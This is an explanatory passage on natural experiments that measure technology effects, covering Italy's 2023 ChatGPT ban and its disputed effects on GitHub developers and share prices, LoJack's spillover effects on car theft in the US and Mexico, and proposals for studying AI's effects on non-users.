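In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat histories and personal details to other users. Italy's data protection authority then concluded that OpenAI was breaking European privacy law and ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data in training.

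Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* why the ban suited research. The regulator acted to protect privacy, not because of ChatGPT's economic effects, and hardly anyone expected the decision. The many Italians who already used the tool all lost access on the same day, so researchers did not have to compare eager early adopters with everyone else.

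### Conflicting results for programmers

Three studies used difference-in-differences to compare Italian developers on GitHub with those in other European countries. GitHub is a site where programmers store code and work on shared projects, and its public records show what each person did and when.

Within three weeks of the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by about half for two working days and then recovered. The paper used data on more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. Output here meant software releases, which are finished versions that other people can download, and it fell only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these developers published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage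 points.

Among developers who listed an organisation, total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly. None of the four measures changed significantly among developers who listed no organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures in two groups for an effect in those two days, making eight comparisons, so the single clear result may be due to chance.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It compared four working days before the ban with four after it began, for more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced developers became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day (the average was 23%), and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed.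 Experienced developers became slightly less likely to resolve reported problems, which is often routine work.

ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite research in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people who read the answers missed the errors 39% of the time. Beginners take longer to find such errors. Kreitmeir and Raschky also suggest that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

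Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it, counting each developer's new projects, code updates and proposed changes. During the ban, the count fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to similar developers elsewhere, and they inferred that access to ChatGPT raises productivity by 6.4%. Italian developers averaged about six of these actions a week, so each lost about one and a half over the ban.

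Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, and it had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More established developers showed no significant change.

Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing, which includes reviewing other people's code, reporting problems and joining discussions. This claim is much less convincing. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban. It rose afterwards to 9.6% above its pre-ban level, but Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so access alone can't explain the difference. Developers may have been catching up on reviews they had put off, or something else may have changed in Italy that May.

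### Why the results differ

Bonabi and colleagues criticise the four-day study for its short window, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. The short window can't fully explain the disagreement, because the largest fall in output in their own weekly results, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban. That week includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

The way each team measured output doesn't seem to explain it either. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a developer produced anything on a given day, but they got broadly similar results when they counted actions instead.

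The two studies defined beginners differently. In one, they were people whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, about half the sample, and in the other they were the newest quarter. Account age is a rough guide to experience, because a veteran programmer can open a new account. It is also possible that beginners gained briefly and then lost. The improvement that Kreitmeir and Raschky found peaked on the second day and then shrank.

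Some Italians got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after it began, as did use of Tor, which hides a user's location. If many developers kept using ChatGPT this way, the studies would underestimate the effect of losing it. Kreitmeir and Raschky first attributed the fall in releases to the time it takes to set up these tools.

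Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people had a VPN by then, and got similar results. But searches for VPNs jumped that week, so the check is weak.

The teams also disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude remained available. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, kept working. Output fell by 5.2% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. Bonabi and colleagues consider these figures similar and conclude that few people switched to Copilot. Switching could explain the smaller drop in supported languages, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did.

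Another weakness is that only one country had a ban. If output in three countries varied purely by chance, Italy would do worst one time in three. Kreitmeir and Raschky partly addressed this by repeating their analysis for an earlier week and for the week before Easter 2022. They found no similar pattern in either.

Based on the longer study, a modest overall loss is more likely than no loss, but it is unclear whether beginners gained or lost. ChatGPT was much worse at programming in early 2023 than AI models are now, so these figures don't measure what developers would lose today.

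### Share prices during the ban

Bertomeu and colleagues looked at investors' reactions instead. They rated Italian companies by how much of their work generative AI could do or assist with, and matched them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value relative to the less exposed ones. The losses were largest among smaller and newer companies.

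The 9% figure is the gap between exposed companies and others, so, as in the contest for twenty interviews, it does not measure the total effect. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. A 9% gap could arise if exposed companies fell by 9% and others stayed the same, or if exposed companies fell by 4.5% and others rose by 4.5%. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may have helped some large, established companies by holding back smaller rivals. They also warn that it is hard to know how the whole market would have moved without the ban.

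Share prices also reflect what investors expect in later years. The share prices of exposed companies did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, perhaps because investors feared further regulation. Companies may also have found the ban harder to get around than independent programmers did, since many employers don't allow VPNs on their networks.

During the ban, the gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened, which made trading more expensive for all investors, including any who had never used ChatGPT. The gap widened less for companies with more foreign shareholders, who still had access to ChatGPT. This suggests that when some investors use AI to understand a company, trading its shares becomes cheaper for others too.

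### What the ban left out

The ban reduced ChatGPT use throughout Italy, so a comparison of all Italian developers with all French ones includes any effect that the Italians had on each other, which a per-user trial can miss. But the GitHub records do not show who had been using ChatGPT, so the researchers could not measure non-users separately.

Suppose a third of Italian developers had used ChatGPT, and that users and non-users normally had equal output. The 6.4% fall could mean that each user lost 19% of their output and non-users lost nothing. It could also mean that each user lost 12% and each non-user lost 3.6%, perhaps because colleagues took longer to review their code. In the second case, ChatGPT had been helping people who did not use it, and a trial comparing users with non-users would subtract that benefit from its estimate of the tool's effect.

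The ban may also have affected programmers in the comparison countries. Programmers from several countries often work on the same open-source project, so a French developer may have had to wait for an Italian colleague's code. In one check, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italians with foreigners working on the same projects. This holds the difficulty of the project constant, but it uses the foreigners the ban was most likely to affect.

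The biggest limitation is that ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so employers, schools and publishers had barely started to adapt to it. Removing a tool for a month also doesn't recreate a world in which nobody ever had it, a problem that switchback experiments share. The developer studies therefore mostly measure what users lose immediately when a tool disappears, which is close to a per-user test in reverse.

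### A hidden tracker that protects other people's cars

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If the owner reports the car stolen, police switch on the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US economic research organisation NBER, police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with LoJack and $4,000 without it.

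LoJack needed the cooperation of local police, so it spread one market at a time. It started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt used this gradual rollout to measure the device's effects in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, published in 1998. Their data covered 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study. Cities without LoJack showed how theft was changing in its absence.

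After LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Yet only about 2% of cars in a typical market had the device after five years. Other factors also affected theft in those cities, but Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year.

At that rate, installing 2,000 LoJack devices in a city with 100,000 cars and 2,000 thefts a year would prevent about 667 of those thefts. The annual risk of having a car stolen would fall from 2% to 1.33% for every owner, because thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack. A trial that gave LoJack to randomly chosen owners would therefore show no effect on theft. In the earlier notation, the direct effect is zero and the spillover accounts for the whole reduction. About 98% of the prevented thefts would have been of cars without LoJack.

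The trial would still detect that owners got their cars back more often and with less damage. But Ayres and Levitt estimated that owners who install the device receive less than 10% of its total benefit. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional device was up to 15 times its cost. People therefore bought too few devices, and the discounts that some insurers offered were far too small to correct this.

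A small number of LoJack devices can have such a large effect partly because of "chop shops", where criminals take stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. If 3% of cars have LoJack, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one with the device, and a shop that handles 100 has a 95% chance. A single tracked car can lead police to the whole operation, and NBER reports that LoJack helped to break up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few per cent of adoption, whereas margins at German petrol stations rose only after all local rivals had adopted pricing software.

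Thieves can't see which cars have LoJack, so they steal fewer cars, with or without the device. Freelancer.com's Bid Writer also affected non-users because its use was hidden. Employers couldn't tell which tailored letters came from the tool, so they trusted all of them less. This harmed applicants who wrote their own tailored letters, whereas LoJack protects car owners who don't have it.

The gradual spread of LoJack does not by itself prove that LoJack caused the fall in theft. The company may have entered cities when theft was unusually high and about to fall anyway, and crime rates were changing quickly in those years. But other crimes did not change appreciably when LoJack arrived, so these cities were not simply becoming safer. Car theft also fell somewhat in the rest of the state, which suggests that thieves had not just moved to the suburbs. Part of the fall could still have another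 cause specific to car theft. For example, police who agreed to work with LoJack may also have begun to take stolen cars more seriously.

### When thieves know which cars to avoid

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the same device had a different effect in Mexico. From 2001, Ford installed LoJack for free in certain new models sold in four Mexican states. Its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. The table shows how insured thefts changed.

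| Cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Ford models with LoJack, in the four states | 247 | −119 (−48%) |
| The same models in other states, without LoJack | 42 | +22 (+52%) |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%), not statistically significant |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (+5%), not statistically significant |

The 22 extra thefts amount to 18% of the 119 that LoJack prevented. The increase was greatest in nearby states, where thefts of these models rose by 156%. This makes sense if thieves wanted parts for particular models and went elsewhere to get them.

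The size of this displacement is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro 2008), concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of those prevented. The estimates for other car models are also very imprecise. The margin of error around the 298 fewer thefts in the four states includes both a benefit several times larger than the 119 and a small increase in theft. The study therefore shows that some non-users were worse off, but not whether non-users as a whole were.

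Comparing Fords that had LoJack with the same models elsewhere would have exaggerated the benefit. Theft risk fell to 52% of its earlier level for the Fords with LoJack and rose to 152% for the others, so LoJack would have appeared to reduce theft by 66% instead of 48%. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for existing trends in each state, instead of using difference-in-differences. Comparing owners with non-owners thus understates the effect on theft in the United States and overstates it in Mexico.

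Some Ford owners in Mexico were also protected by other people's devices. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. But the fall in theft risk was nearly as large in the second year (44%) as in the first (51%). Thieves could not see who had stopped paying, so those who kept the service probably protected those who had cancelled it.

Ford ended the programme in 2006, and the LoJack company began selling the device to any car owner, eventually throughout Mexico. Gonzalez-Navarro expected this to reduce theft generally, as it had in the United States, because thieves would no longer know which cars to avoid.

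### Making AI's effects easier to study

Ayres and Levitt had two advantages that researchers studying AI often lack. LoJack became available in different cities at different times, and crime records included stolen cars whether or not they had the device. Chatbots often launch in many countries at once, and the companies' usage data leave out people who don't use the chatbots. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such data to studying the effects of smoking only in people who buy cigarettes.

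The proposed epidemiology of AI includes cohort studies, which follow the same people over time and record their AI use and their health. One would follow teenagers with no previous diagnosis of depression, measure their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and app records, and see who became depressed. The results would be hard to interpret, because teenagers at risk of depression may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, and the chatbot may change during the study.

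Such a study would also need to record how many of each teenager's classmates use chatbots. A teenager who never uses one might become lonelier if friends start confiding in a chatbot instead of in each other.

Parikh and colleagues also suggest treating policy changes and new versions of AI systems as natural experiments. When a government passes an AI law or a company changes its safety filters, people's exposure to AI changes for reasons that have little to do with their health. Policy changes are probably more useful for studying adoption, because laws differ between countries. A new version often reaches everyone at about the same time, although a company could release it region by region, as LoJack's makers did with their device.

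Researchers could also study hospitals, some of which use AI to help decide which emergency patients to treat first. If hospitals adopt such a system at different times, researchers can compare waiting times and deaths among all patients, using records that hospitals already keep. They would have to check whether hospitals adopted the system because they were already improving or struggling, and whether its adoption led patients to move between hospitals.

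Some recent studies of AI already measure effects on non-users, including the 2025 study of the Bid Writer and the 2026 study of self-published ebooks. The Bid Writer study would have been much stronger if the tool had launched for web programming a year before internet marketing. The researchers could then have compared how employers treated unassisted letters in the two markets, although a year's delay would also have given ChatGPT more time to spread in both.

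Parikh and colleagues argue that AI companies should have to share data with independent researchers. To study adoption, researchers would need to know when each tool became available in each place and how many people there used it, but they would not need anyone's conversations. They could combine this data with existing records on jobs, schools or health, which include non-users. The dates would also spare them from inferring adoption from changes in behaviour, as they had to with German petrol stations.
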